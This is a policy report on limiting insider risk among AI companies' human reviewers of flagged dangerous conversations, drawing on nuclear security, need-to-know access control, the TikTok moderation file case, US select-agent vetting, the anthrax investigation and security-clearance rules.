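Bunn and Sagan wrote their guide for managers of nuclear facilities, where insiders carried out or assisted every theft of material whose circumstances are known. They drew its ten lessons from failures in several fields, including banking and intelligence. The cases show how protection breaks down but not how often, because nobody writes up the years without incidents.

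Bunn and Sagan's first lesson is that organisations that see their staff as a carefully chosen elite tend to believe insider threats exist elsewhere, whereas casinos and diamond mines assume that some employees steal. An AI company that recruits reviewers for their commitment to safety could easily make this mistake. Bunn and Sagan also warn against relying on background checks, because people can change after passing them and even loyal staff can give in to coercion.

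Colleagues often see warning signs and do nothing. Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and talked of holy war. None of his fellow union members appears to have reported it, and Yemeni authorities arrested him in 2010 over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. In one study of computer sabotage, 97% of the perpetrators had already worried a supervisor or colleague, but the figure is of limited use because it leaves out worrying employees who never sabotaged anything. An experiment by MITRE, a US research nonprofit, gives firmer evidence of under-reporting. Researchers sent employees a series of messages modelled on real approaches by foreign adversaries, and no more than 39% of the incidents led to a report, according to MITRE's *Economic Espionage*. The 83 defence cases are more encouraging. Someone had noticed concerning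 behaviour in 32 of them, and somebody reported it in 23 of those.

Insiders also learn how the defences work. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. Bunn and Sagan advise monitoring most closely the people who know most about the safeguards. In a review team, those would be the investigators and the staff who maintain the access logs.

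Monitoring can fail when frequent false alarms lead people to ignore it. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a US site that stores weapons-grade uranium. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had stopped checking. False alarms could also lead security staff to ignore software that alerts them whenever a reviewer opens an unusual number of files. Bunn and Sagan recommend removing pointless rules for a similar reason, since people who get used to ignoring one rule are more likely to ignore others.

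Other lessons concern threats that managers tend not to plan for. Groups of insiders accounted for about a tenth of the crimes in one database, yet many nuclear sites plan for a single thief. Some insiders do great harm without wanting to kill anyone, as the scientist suspected of the 2001 anthrax letters may have done. Bunn and Sagan also advise preparing for prevention to fail. An AI company can't make a former reviewer forget a method, but it can record who saw which bypass and fix it as soon as it suspects a leak.

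### Reviewers beside millions of users

A thief who wants nuclear material generally needs help from an insider, but a person who wants a dangerous answer from a chatbot can open an account and ask for it. So it is reasonable to ask why a company should worry about a few hundred reviewers when millions of strangers can question the same model.

On numbers alone, the objection is right. If a service has 100 million users and 1 in 10,000 is malicious, it has 10,000 malicious users. At the same rate, the expected number of malicious reviewers in a team of 500 is 0.05. A malicious reviewer would have to be 200,000 times as dangerous as the average malicious user for the two groups to pose equal risks. Customers with special permissions are a closer comparison, and they may also outnumber reviewers. If one life-sciences company gave all 10,000 of its possible exemptions from Anthropic's biology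 filters to different people, there would be a 63% chance, at the same rate, that at least one of them was malicious.

Still, the average malicious user gets very little, because the safeguards stop most dangerous requests. A reviewer with search rights can read the answers that got through, sometimes with an expert's verdict attached, and one with a helpful-only model faces no refusals. A factor of 200,000 is hard to believe for a reviewer who sees one exchange at a time, but more plausible for one who can export the confirmed breaches or question an unrestricted model. Few people have that kind of access, and a company can protect itself against them at little cost.

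The insider risk is also a weak argument against having reviewers at all. If 500 reviewers together stopped just one user as dangerous as a malicious reviewer, they would prevent 20 times as much expected harm as they add.

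## Need-to-know access to flagged material

A company can keep its reviewers and still reduce what each of them sees. Under the usual rule, *need-to-know*, people see only what their present task requires, and neither trust, rank nor curiosity entitles them to more. In the US government's version, someone who already holds the information decides whether a colleague requires it for official duties, according to the *need-to-know* entry in the glossary of NIST, the national standards agency.

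Need to know is a separate condition from trust. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines an "authorized person" as someone who is eligible to see classified information, has signed a non-disclosure agreement and has a need to know. By the same logic, a toxicologist who has passed all of an AI company's checks still should not open an exchange about malware.

Need-to-know is closely related to *least privilege*, which limits what an account or a program can do. Fraunhofer's *Need To Know*, a page from the German research organisation, treats the two as one idea, with need-to-know usually applied to people and least privilege to processes. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, applies least privilege to human users as well. The distinction is useful for a review team because a reviewer may need to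 read a protocol without needing permission to download it.

*Separation of duties* divides a job so that nobody can abuse it alone. NIST recommends, for example, that the staff who administer access not also administer the audit records. Without that division, an investigator could follow the other two principles, opening a file for a good reason and from a read-only account, and still misuse it unnoticed if the same person keeps the log.

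NIST published the current edition of the catalogue in 2020. The controls it added or revised in a minor release in August 2025 do not concern access.

The catalogue also distinguishes systems by whether a reader can pass information on. Under *discretionary* access control, anyone who may open a document can share it, as in most office software. Under *mandatory* access control, the system blocks transfers to people without authorisation. A review queue needs the mandatory kind, because otherwise one careless reviewer could share flagged material with people who aren't authorised to see it. As NIST points out, both kinds work only inside the system. They can't stop a reviewer from passing on what they remember.

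### A review in three tiers

In practice, need-to-know means showing different people different parts of the same exchange. The design below draws on general security guidance and is not any one company's published procedure. The example is the invented case of the user whose laboratory procedure kept failing until the model supplied a corrected protocol.

The first reader sees the user's request, a short description of the answer, the classifier's score and a summary of the account's earlier flags. Software has masked the protocol and the user's name. NIST recommends this kind of masking or redaction when information moves between systems with different security rules. The first reader can often dismiss the case or ban the user on this evidence alone. The design depends on AI to write the description, because a human writer would have to read the protocol. Some requests contain the dangerous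 idea themselves and also need masking.

The specialist sees only the protocol and the question of whether the correction would work, not the user's identity or the rest of the queue. Access begins when a manager assigns the case and ends when the specialist answers. The software blocks copying, printing and downloading, but preventing photographs requires a room without phones. Charnock and colleagues list supervised document rooms and escorts among the safeguards from other industries that AI companies could adopt for outside evaluators.

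The investigator sees the full record, including the user's identity, the whole conversation, any linked accounts and the specialist's verdict. Only two or three people should have this access, and only for serious cases.

Suppose a team of 40 first readers, five specialists and two investigators receives 1,000 flagged exchanges a month. If all 47 people can open everything, there are 47,000 possible pairings of a person with a dangerous passage. If first readers can't open the dangerous passages, specialists can open only the 200 that first readers send up, and investigators can open only the ten most serious, there are 1,020. If each of the 200 goes to a single specialist, there are 220. The danger falls by less than the number of pairings does, since the 200 are presumably the worst of the 1,000.

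Flagged material sometimes has to leave the system, perhaps to go to the police or the maker of a vulnerable program. NIST describes a rule requiring two authorised people to approve such an action, and suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. It also warns organisations to consider what happens when public safety requires an immediate response. Before any release, someone should check how well the recipient will protect the material and whether they need all of it. For example, a police officer may need the user's name and request but not the protocol.

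The system should log each time someone opens a file, and somebody outside the review team should read the logs. A log that nobody reads can only help an investigation after a leak. Anthropic plans to centralise the logs of its critical AI development work and have AI search them for, among other things, "concerning behavior by insiders" (quoted in the blog thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). This plan may not extend to review queues.

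Logging can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web reports that the setting that turned off the biology filters for Anthropic's contractors also stopped the recording of flagged traffic for eleven months. Someone checking a log can't tell from its entries alone that others are missing, so they also need an independent count of how many there should be.

Once the case is closed, the company deletes the protocol and keeps the decision, along with a list of who read what. But the user may appeal, the police may want evidence, and engineers may want the exchange to test their classifiers. A workable rule would set a deletion date and require a named person to justify each exception. Permissions need the same treatment, because people change jobs and keep access they no longer use. NIST recommends reviewing them regularly.

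Microsoft documents some of this for the OpenAI models offered through its Azure cloud service. According to Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, only authorised employees can open flagged prompts and answers. They must use secure workstations, and a team manager must approve access when the need arises. For services deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are located there too. Microsoft's terms for AI previews also limit staff review to authorised employees checking data that has triggered its automated systems. These rules restrict who opens an exchange and when, but the people who open it see the prompts and answers themselves, which is more than a first reader would see in the tiered design.

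No Microsoft employee reviews flagged exchanges from Azure customers approved for modified monitoring. That removes the insider risk posed by reviewers, but also the human judgement that might have caught a customer misusing the service.

The table separates measures that companies describe from those based on general guidance. A company may well use measures from the second group without saying so publicly.

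| Measure | Basis |
|---|---|
| Access for authorised staff only | Documented by Microsoft; OpenAI also says it limits access |
| Secure computers or systems | Documented by Microsoft and by OpenAI |
| A manager's approval at the time of need | Documented by Microsoft |
| Redacted text for the first reader | Adapted from NIST's advice on transfers between systems |
| Accounts that expire, supervised reading rooms | Suggested by Charnock and colleagues for outside evaluators |
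| Two-person approval for export | Adapted from NIST's advice on sensitive actions |
| Logs that someone reads | Recommended by NIST; Anthropic plans it for AI development |
| Deletion after the decision | Inferred from the danger of large collections |

### Anthropic's move to individual exemptions

Anthropic has documented one case of narrowing access, though for customers rather than reviewers. By May 2025 it was already exempting some users from its biology classifiers, and a large organisation could receive an exemption for everyone in it.

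On 19 November 2025 Anthropic began granting exemptions to individual employees of large organisations. It still assesses the security of the whole organisation, but only employees who demonstrably need the unfiltered model now get it. The same month it added criteria for judging whether an organisation's activities or intended use of Claude could substantially increase the overall risk of harm.

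Under the old arrangement, belonging to an approved organisation was enough to get access, so a pharmaceutical company's accountants could in principle have had the same exemption as its virologists. NIST warns of a similar problem with permissions attached to job roles, which are simple to administer but can give some people in the role more access than their work requires. A review team would repeat the mistake if it let everyone with the title "biology reviewer" open every biology exchange.

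Individual exemptions also limit what a thief can gain. Anthropic considers it unlikely, though not implausible, that an attacker would exploit a trusted customer, for instance by stealing the key that connects the customer's software to the model. It pays vendors to search the dark web for such keys. With fewer people exempt, there should be fewer keys worth stealing. It is unclear how much the change reduced access, since Anthropic doesn't say how many people lost it.

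### The TikTok training file

Social media companies have had to control access to dangerous material for much longer than AI companies, and the best-documented failure involves images of child sexual abuse. In August 2022, Forbes reported that moderators working on TikTok's content for the outsourcing firm Teleperformance could open a training file containing hundreds of these images.

Former staff called the file the DRR, short for "Daily Required Reading". They described it as a spreadsheet with thousands of examples of material removed from TikTok, sorted into tabs by subject. Moderators used it to decide which rule a new post had broken. Whitney Turner, who worked in El Paso, Texas, estimated that child abuse made up about a quarter of the file. Some moderators in unrelated roles could not see this material, but hundreds of people across the two companies could, according to the sources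 Forbes interviewed.

Teleperformance's El Paso office allowed no paper and dismissed any moderator caught with a phone. The pandemic made these rules much harder to enforce. In 2021, 70% of the firm's 420,000 employees worked from home. Nasser, a former moderator, said that people at home could film the spreadsheet with a phone and send the recording to friends. Nasser doubted that the firm could have traced it.

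Rapid growth made matters worse. A former manager said that some of the people who trained and led moderators lacked the proper clearances themselves. The file also seems to have grown, since a moderator in Idaho recalled that staff rarely deleted anything from it. Another moderator, AnaSofia Lerma, had to watch a sexual video of a child during training but never encountered such material in the job that followed, so a need-to-know rule would have kept Lerma from seeing it.

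Turner reported the file to the FBI and met an agent. TikTok told Forbes that its training materials had "strict access controls" and contained no visual examples of child sexual abuse, but conceded that outside firms might have their own processes. It said it lacked the details to confirm that the DRR existed. Teleperformance said it did not use videos with explicit child abuse in training or store such material in its "calibration tools". It would not explain what those tools were or say how many people had access through the DRR.

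*Class action suit launched over Teleperformance working conditions* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2023) reports that Teleperformance later said an internal audit had found no evidence that anyone had used such images in training or had access to them. The case against the companies therefore rests on former workers, whose account is hard to dismiss because several of them, from two offices, described the same file.

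US law already imposed something close to need-to-know. A company that kept such images after reporting them had to minimise the number of employees with access, store the images securely and destroy them if the police asked. If the workers are right, a convenient training aid spread through two companies despite this legal duty.

Tighter control was evidently possible. In March 2023, Teleperformance staff in Tunis who reviewed TikTok videos handled some queues in a restricted-access room, according to The Star's *TikTok’s moderators still review child abuse despite vow to exit* (2023). The firm had promised in 2022 to stop this kind of work.

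### What carries over to weapons content

The DRR grew out of the ordinary need to teach new moderators which content is allowed, and real examples are the easiest way to do that. An AI company that trains reviewers on real failures would create a similar file of answers that the model should have refused, sorted by topic and labelled by experts.

David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown and former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, told Forbes that companies can teach these distinctions without using content from the platform. This should be even easier with weapons content. A trainer can write an exchange about an invented toxin, with a method that would never work, to show reviewers how much detail is too much. Specialists who have to judge whether methods work would still need to see some real methods.

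The risks from phones and home offices apply to dangerous protocols as well as abuse images, as does the risk from the gap between a client's rules and a contractor's practice. But each viewing of an abuse image harms the child again, as the former prosecutor Mary Graw Leary explained to Forbes, whereas a protocol hurts people only if someone acts on it. Copying controls are also less effective for protocols than for images, and limiting the number of readers matters more, because a reader can memorise the key step. The legal duty to minimise access applies to abuse images, so a company that wants the same limits for a toxin protocol has to set them itself.

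### When readers see too little

Hiding part of an exchange does no harm if the reader does not need that part. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the difficult cases for an outside evaluator testing a company's AI system. A problem arises when the information the company wants to keep private (*P*) overlaps with the information the evaluator requires (*R*). For a reviewer who only has to decide on a ban, the corrected protocol usually belongs to *P* but not to *R*, so it can be redacted. A specialist who has to check the protocol needs to see it, so it belongs to both and redaction cannot help.

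Nobody can be sure what belongs in *R* before reading the exchange. Suppose the first reader sees a request to raise the yield of a bacterial toxin whose name is masked. Vaccine makers grow some toxins in bulk to inactivate them, so the request may be routine. But the hidden answer might show that the user had asked to keep the toxin active and make it easy to inhale. A reader without that detail could dismiss a real threat, while a more suspicious reader, given an equally vague summary of an innocent case, could ban a vaccine researcher. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that evaluators with too little access or context can both miss dangerous capabilities and exaggerate them.

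Patterns across many exchanges are even easier to miss. Anthropic and OpenAI both expect a non-expert's weapons project to take weeks or months, and Anthropic expects it to involve dozens of queries. Suppose six of those queries are flagged, each from a different account, and the system distributes them at random among 20 reviewers. The chance that at least one reviewer sees three or more is about 4%. Otherwise, no reviewer sees more than two, and two odd questions from different accounts are unlikely to look like a project.

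Software can group the exchanges before anyone reads them, if it can tell that the accounts belong together. The grouping need not reveal who the users are. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version of an AI model an arbitrary label, so that evaluators can tell versions apart without learning how the company built them. A review system could label users the same way, so that a reviewer would know "user 4172" had asked five related questions but not the user's name.

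Labels help only with connections that the software has already found. Bucknall and colleagues note that an evaluator who can only ask whether a particular item is in a dataset may be unable to search it for harmful material in general. An investigator who must name a file before opening it has the same problem, because the most important file may be one that nobody has thought to request.

### The 9/11 Commission's objection

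The best-known criticism of need-to-know comes from the 9/11 Commission, which argued in its 2004 report that the rule assumes someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. The commission also said that officials risked punishment for sharing too much, while almost nobody was punished for sharing too little.

In one of the commission's examples, the CIA knew in January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had a US visa, and learned in March that his associate Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Neither man was added to the watchlist until late August 2001. When an FBI agent then asked to join the search for Mihdhar, colleagues refused because they misunderstood the rules separating intelligence work from criminal investigations. Both men took part in the attacks less than three weeks after being added to the watchlist.

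An AI company could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. A biology reviewer might see an odd question about a pathogen while a cyber reviewer sees an attempt to break into a laboratory's ordering system, and neither may have access to the other's queue. The incentives are similar too, because a manager who lets a recipe leak will be held responsible, but nobody may ever learn that two reviewers each saw part of the same plot.

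The commission still wanted some limits on access. It proposed that agencies first write each report in a form that many people could read. Readers who needed more could ask for it, and the system would record who had opened what. This is close to the tiered design, except that the commission wanted the top layer to be as widely available as possible. A review team could do the same by letting all its reviewers search the redacted summaries and request the rest.

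NIST also guards against excessive secrecy with an audited override. Designated staff can bypass the normal limits in defined emergencies, such as a threat to life, and the system records what they do. An investigator who suspects an imminent attack could immediately open a dozen related files and justify it the next morning. If the reason is poor, the company can withdraw the investigator's override permission.

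This reply has a weakness, because withdrawing permission does not undo the reading. A log may deter an employee who wants to keep the job, but it will do much less to deter someone who is about to leave and has a buyer waiting. Wide, logged access therefore suits information that would do little harm if it leaked. Most of the clues the commission discussed were of this kind, at least in the sense that names, visas and flights do not teach anyone how to carry out an attack. The counterparts in a review queue are account links, payment details and the times and general subjects of requests. A company can share these with all its investigators while restricting access to the protocols.

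That division fails when the evidence of misuse is in the technical content. Two users might ask for different halves of the same method, in questions that look harmless and unrelated to anyone who doesn't know how the halves fit together. To catch them, at least one specialist, or an AI system doing the same job, has to see the unredacted answers across many cases. A specialist who did this would have the most dangerous access on the team, so their log entries would most need independent review.

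## What background vetting can and cannot detect

*Vetting* means checking a person's identity, history and reliability, both before they get access and while they have it. It is good at finding lies about the past but much worse at predicting what an honest applicant will do five years later. Jaros and colleagues found no sign that most of the convicted insiders they studied had taken the job to steal.

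### What each layer can reveal

The *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance*, from the US Federal Select Agent Program, suggests in unusual detail what a laboratory could examine before letting someone handle the most dangerous pathogens. Most of this advice would also work for vetting reviewers at an AI company. The table adapts it, but the row on sanctions lists and most of the last column are inferences.

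| Layer | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity proof | Forged documents, or a face that does not match the photograph | A stolen identity, if nobody meets the applicant |
| Criminal record | Convictions, pending charges and attempts to hide them | Anyone the police never caught, and records from countries that do not share them |
| Employment and education | Invented jobs and degrees | How a person with a genuine career will behave later |
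| Sanctions lists | A name that a government has barred others from dealing with | Aliases, and people no government has listed |
| References | Colleagues' doubts about honesty, judgement or stability | Doubts that a referee prefers not to mention |
| Interview | Gaps in the applicant's story, or contempt for security rules | A practised liar |
| Continued monitoring | A new arrest, or a change in behaviour at work | Private troubles and plans that leave no trace |

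The layers of vetting work better together. For example, the checker uses an applicant's address history to decide which local criminal records to search. How an applicant talks about an old offence can matter more than the offence, because the guidance counts openness in the applicant's favour and a cover-up against them. *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), a report by the US government's biosecurity advisory board (NSABB), recommends speaking to former employers instead of relying on letters of reference.

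Checks before hiring are most useful against infiltrators, who already have something to hide when they apply. The Federal Select Agent Program also lists coercion and major life changes as examples of insider threats. These can arise years after hiring, when only monitoring or an alert colleague could reveal them.

### The US select-agent programme

The closest established model for vetting reviewers is the US system for laboratories that hold *select agents*, which are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. Its rules dealt mostly with shipping until autumn 2001, when somebody mailed anthrax spores to politicians and news organisations. Congress responded by extending the rules to everyone who possesses or uses these agents. Each person with access now needs a security risk assessment from the FBI.

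The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) describes the vetting procedure. Applicants submit a form and fingerprints. Analysts search criminal, immigration and terrorism databases, military records, some mental-health records, Canadian police data and the FBI's own classified files, then decide whether the applicant meets the legal definition of a restricted person. Either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture then grants or denies access.

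The law fixes the grounds for restriction. They cover anyone convicted of or under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, as well as fugitives, users of illegal drugs and people in the country unlawfully. They also cover anyone who has been committed to a mental institution, formally found mentally unfit or dishonourably discharged from the armed forces. Other grounds concern links to terrorism, work for a foreign power and certain nationalities. The FBI can restrict a scientist for using marijuana in the past year, even in a state that allows it.

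Debt is not on the list of disqualifying factors, although outsiders can exploit people who owe money. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) calls this an obvious omission but advises against adding debt, because nobody could say how much should disqualify a student with loans or a foreign scientist with no credit history. Greed may also be a less common motive than it once was. The council cites an analysis of about 170 American spies in which money was the sole motive for 74% of those who began in the 1980s, but for only one of those who began later.

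By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments and restricted 500 people, or about 0.6%. The rate was almost the same in 2009, and two reports published that year interpreted it differently. The NSABB took it as a sign that laboratories screen out unsuitable people before they apply, or that the check deters them. The National Research Council pointed out that an overly lenient check would produce the same rate. Nobody can tell which is right without knowing how many dangerous people apply.

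Approval can take time. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005), 3,855 applications were pending in November 2003, and 628 of them had waited more than 45 days. The FBI cut the total to 401 by June 2004 and cleared the backlog. Laboratories cannot give anyone access before approval, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*.

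Monitoring continues after approval. One automatic service notifies the FBI when the police arrest an approved person, and another reports new encounters between foreign-born applicants and the immigration authorities. But an arrest is a late warning, and many insiders never give the police a reason to notice them.

For the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, the laboratory must also judge each person's suitability, using information like that in the table. The judgement covers the "whole person", so an old offence can count for less if someone has since worked reliably. The Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories to continue these assessments after granting access, and to have a way for staff to report worrying behaviour, including their own. It also encourages laboratories to let people give up access temporarily, for instance during a long illness. A review team could easily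 do the same, so that a reviewer in a crisis could move to harmless work without having to resign or hide the problem.

The programme's definition of access would also be useful to AI companies. A person has access if they possess an agent or could gain possession of it. By that standard, an AI company would vet the administrators who can open the review queue as well as the reviewers. The federal rule covers only the physical material, so someone who reads a protocol for growing a pathogen does not need an FBI assessment. A private company that wanted to screen that reader itself could not search the FBI's classified files.

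### Bruce Ivins

The FBI concluded that an insider, Bruce Ivins, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people and made at least 17 others ill. Ivins had worked since 1980 at the US Army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), investigators traced the spores to a batch that he had created and maintained, ruled out everyone else with access to it, and concluded that he had acted alone. Prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment when he killed himself in July 2008, so no court tested the case.

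The scientific evidence was weaker than the FBI had suggested. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the spores shared genetic features with Ivins's batch, as the FBI said, but that investigators had not fully explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising independently. The expert committee could not establish the spores' origin from the science alone and took no position on Ivins's guilt. It also disputed the claim that only Ivins had the skill to prepare the spores, according to KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011). The FBI replied that its case rested on the whole investigation.

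A separate panel, made up mostly of psychiatrists, reviewed Ivins's medical records with a federal judge's authorisation. It found, according to CBS News' *Panel*, that Ivins had revealed a dangerous side of himself to a psychiatrist about a year before joining the institute. He left his psychiatric history off his medical forms but named the psychiatrist on his disclosure forms. Background investigators neither interviewed her nor read her records. The panel believed that this history would have disqualified him from a secret-level security clearance and kept him away from anthrax.

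Checks after the attacks did no better. The Army granted Ivins a clearance in September 2004, and periodic reinvestigations did not become compulsory until 2009, according to CBS News. He kept access to the anthrax strain until November 2007, when the Army withdrew it after the FBI raided his house. One of the panel's 14 recommendations was to require clearance applicants to consent to the release of their medical records, according to The Washington Times (2011).

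Hindsight makes this case for deeper vetting look stronger than it is. The panel had records going back to 1978 and knew from the start whose to read. A screener would also see the files of the many people with a psychiatric history who never harm anyone. None of the panel's members believed that a bioterrorist profile exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). If Ivins was innocent, the missed warnings are not evidence of how to stop an attacker.

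The investigators asked Ivins for names but did not follow up one that mattered, which was a failure regardless of who sent the letters. An AI company that collects references without contacting any of them would make the same mistake.

### Searching for rare people

After the FBI named Ivins, many people wanted stricter screening of scientists. The NSABB considered the tests that military and nuclear programmes use, and in 2009 it advised against requiring them nationally. It found little evidence that psychological tests, polygraphs, credit checks or medical examinations could identify insiders whom existing checks had missed. Psychological tests often detect major mental illness, but the board thought spotting malevolent intent was "if not impossible, at least extremely difficult". It also feared that heavy screening would drive talented scientists away and isolate those who stayed, which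 could increase insider risk.

The board put more faith in managers who know their staff, and in colleagues who report their worries, than in tests. It based this view mostly on the opinions of people it consulted, so the evidence for good leadership was not much stronger than the evidence for tests.

Screening is difficult partly because malicious insiders are rare. In its 2003 study of polygraphs, the National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,598 loyal employees. Raising the threshold for failure would reduce the false alarms to about 40, but eight spies would then pass.

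The same calculation works for any test. Let *p* be the share of applicants who are malicious, *s* the share of malicious applicants who fail the test, and *f* the share of honest applicants who fail it. The chance that someone who fails is malicious is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In the council's example of the sensitive test, one in 1,000 people tested is a spy, and 80% of spies and about 16% of honest people fail, so roughly one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. If only one in 10,000 applicants for a reviewer's job is malicious, about one in 2,000 of those who fail the same test would be malicious. For at least half of those who fail to be malicious, the test could fail no more than about one in 12,500 honest applicants.

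Suppose an AI company uses this test on 600 applicants for 500 posts. It would reject about 96 honest people, and there is a 94% chance that none of the 600 was malicious. But it would also cut the chance of having at least one malicious person in a team of 500 from 4.9% to about 1.2%. Whether that justifies the rejections depends on how easily the company can replace the people it rejects. It may have plenty of candidates for general review. Far fewer people can judge whether a virology protocol would work, and turning away one in six of them could delay the review of serious cases.

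Few real tests are likely to do this well. The 2003 study found polygraphs much less reliable for general screening than for questions about a specific incident. Written integrity tests can predict ordinary misconduct such as theft, but no research had linked their results to the kinds of betrayal that worry national-security agencies. Personality tests screen for disorders, but most terrorists don't have one. In samples of imprisoned terrorists, mental illness was no more common than in the general population.

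An inaccurate test can still deter some bad applicants or prompt others to confess. It can also make managers complacent. The council quotes a warning from a society of occupational psychologists that theft could rise if an employer introduces an integrity test and then drops its other precautions. A review team would run the same risk if it vetted its staff well but stopped reading the access logs.

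Checks on records avoid many false alarms because they establish facts instead of guessing how someone might behave. For example, a university can confirm whether it awarded a degree. An applicant who lied about having one has already deceived the employer, regardless of what they might have done later.

### Applicants under false identities

A record check is useful only if the record belongs to the applicant. North Korea has exploited this by placing technology workers in remote jobs abroad, often under stolen names, to earn money for its government. In July 2025 the Department of Justice announced that Christina Chapman, of Arizona, had received 102 months in prison for helping such workers pose as Americans. The scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived more than 300 US companies and brought in over $17 million. Chapman kept the employers' laptops at her home so that the workers appeared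 to be in the United States.

Some of these workers have accessed sensitive material. In June 2025 the department described a related scheme in which someone overseas opened export-controlled files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

KnowBe4, a US security training company, disclosed in 2024 that it had hired a North Korean IT worker as a software engineer under a stolen identity. The applicant had passed four video interviews, and the background check was clean because the identity belonged to a real American. Monitoring software flagged the new employee's laptop after it began loading malware. The interviews and the background check had both failed because they relied on the same false identity.

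Another database search would not have helped much. Applicants for an FBI select-agent assessment must be physically in the United States, and the person who takes their fingerprints must sign the card. An AI company can get some of this protection by checking identity documents in person and handing over the work computer at an office. That would stop someone who works from abroad through a laptop in Arizona, but not an infiltrator who shows up with good forged documents. Remote-only hiring removes even this protection, which is a good reason not to use it for people who read the worst exchanges.

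### What the EU Code asks of AI companies

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is one of the few official documents that ask AI companies to vet people. Companies can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The lead drafters of its safety and security chapter expected the relevant duties to cover only about five to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

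According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Code sets out four measures against insider threats. One is background checks on employees and contractors who could access the *parameters* of an unreleased model, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anyone who steals the parameters can run the model without the company's safeguards.

A reviewer who reads flagged exchanges does not need the model's parameters, so this measure may not cover reviewers. It would probably cover an engineer who helps run the servers but has never seen a dangerous answer. It makes sense for the Code to start with the parameters, because a stolen model can answer any number of questions. But a company could comply fully with the measure and still let unvetted contractors read confirmed recipes.

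Companies that sign the Code must also adopt a safety framework and notify the EU's AI Office of it. The framework need only describe the company's precautions at a high level, so the public may still not learn who gets vetted or how. OpenAI's public account of human review, for instance, does not mention background checks. Outsiders therefore have no published standard for judging any checks it makes, and the company could make them less strict without breaking a public promise.

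### Legal limits and fairness

The law does not let employers look into everything that could be relevant. The Federal Select Agent Program tells laboratories that even the suitability rules for work with the most dangerous pathogens do not override employment or privacy law. AI companies have no special vetting law to rely on, so they usually have less freedom to investigate people than these laboratories do.

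In the United States, federal law bars most private employers from giving applicants polygraph tests or asking them medical questions before offering a job. An employer that buys a background report needs the applicant's written permission, and the NSABB noted that state and local laws may forbid credit checks. EU data-protection law generally allows a private employer to process criminal records only where EU or national law authorises it. A company with reviewers in several countries may therefore be unable to run the same checks on all of them, and the records it obtains will vary in quality.

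Strict rules can also be unfair to people who pose no danger. When the National Research Council reviewed the FBI assessment in 2009, a disqualifying conviction led to a permanent ban, however old it was. Officials deciding on government security clearances could already weigh the age and circumstances of an offence. The council thought select-agent applicants should at least be able to raise these on appeal.

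Steven Hatfill's case shows why suspicious details should not be treated as proof. He had worked at Ivins's institute and became publicly known as a person of interest in the anthrax case in August 2002. He had had access to the right strain, appeared to know how to spread anthrax by post, and had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats it. The Department of Justice later cleared him because he had never been able to enter the rooms that held the batch. The prescriptions were also consistent with treatment for an infection he had at the time.

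By 2009, 58 people had appealed against the FBI's decisions and 22 had won, although they could appeal only on the ground that the facts were wrong. A company that rejects a reviewer should therefore give its reasons and let the person answer them.

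## Security clearances, nationality rules and classified subject matter

Governments can investigate people far more deeply than private employers can. A *security clearance* is a government's decision, after such an investigation, that a person is eligible to see classified information. US companies cannot buy clearances. An AI company usually has no grounds to request them for its reviewers, even if it would like them all to have one, because few flagged exchanges are likely to contain classified information.

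### Why a company cannot buy a clearance

Under the US rules for contractors in the eCFR, a company needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it before it can handle classified information. It cannot apply on its own behalf, and the work must require such information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations, checks that the need is genuine, according to its *Submitting a Sponsorship Request External*. The company must also be located in the United States, have senior officials who hold clearances, and be free of foreign control that would conflict with the national interest. It needs further approval to store classified documents on its own premises.

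Individual staff also need clearances. Suppose a defence agency hires an AI company to test a model against classified material, and three of the company's 30 biology reviewers will do the work. The company can request clearances for those three. Under the rules, contractors must request as few clearances as they can and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees". A company also cannot request clearances for a subcontractor's employees, so a firm that supplies reviewers would need its own sponsor.

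Hiring someone who already has a clearance can avoid much of the wait, because agencies generally have to accept each other's clearance decisions. This helps only if the new job also involves classified work. A reviewer who leaves a defence contractor for a company that does no classified work can lose the clearance, which also ends the government's continuing checks on that person.

### How long the government takes

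The latest government-wide figures on vetting times come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) of the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting. From January to March 2026, high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, took an average of 148 days against a target of 75. Moderate-risk cases, which include Secret clearances, took an average of 85 days against a target of 40. These times run from when an agency begins collecting information from the applicant to the recorded decision, so they exclude the time a company spends finding a sponsor. They also exclude the slowest tenth of cases.

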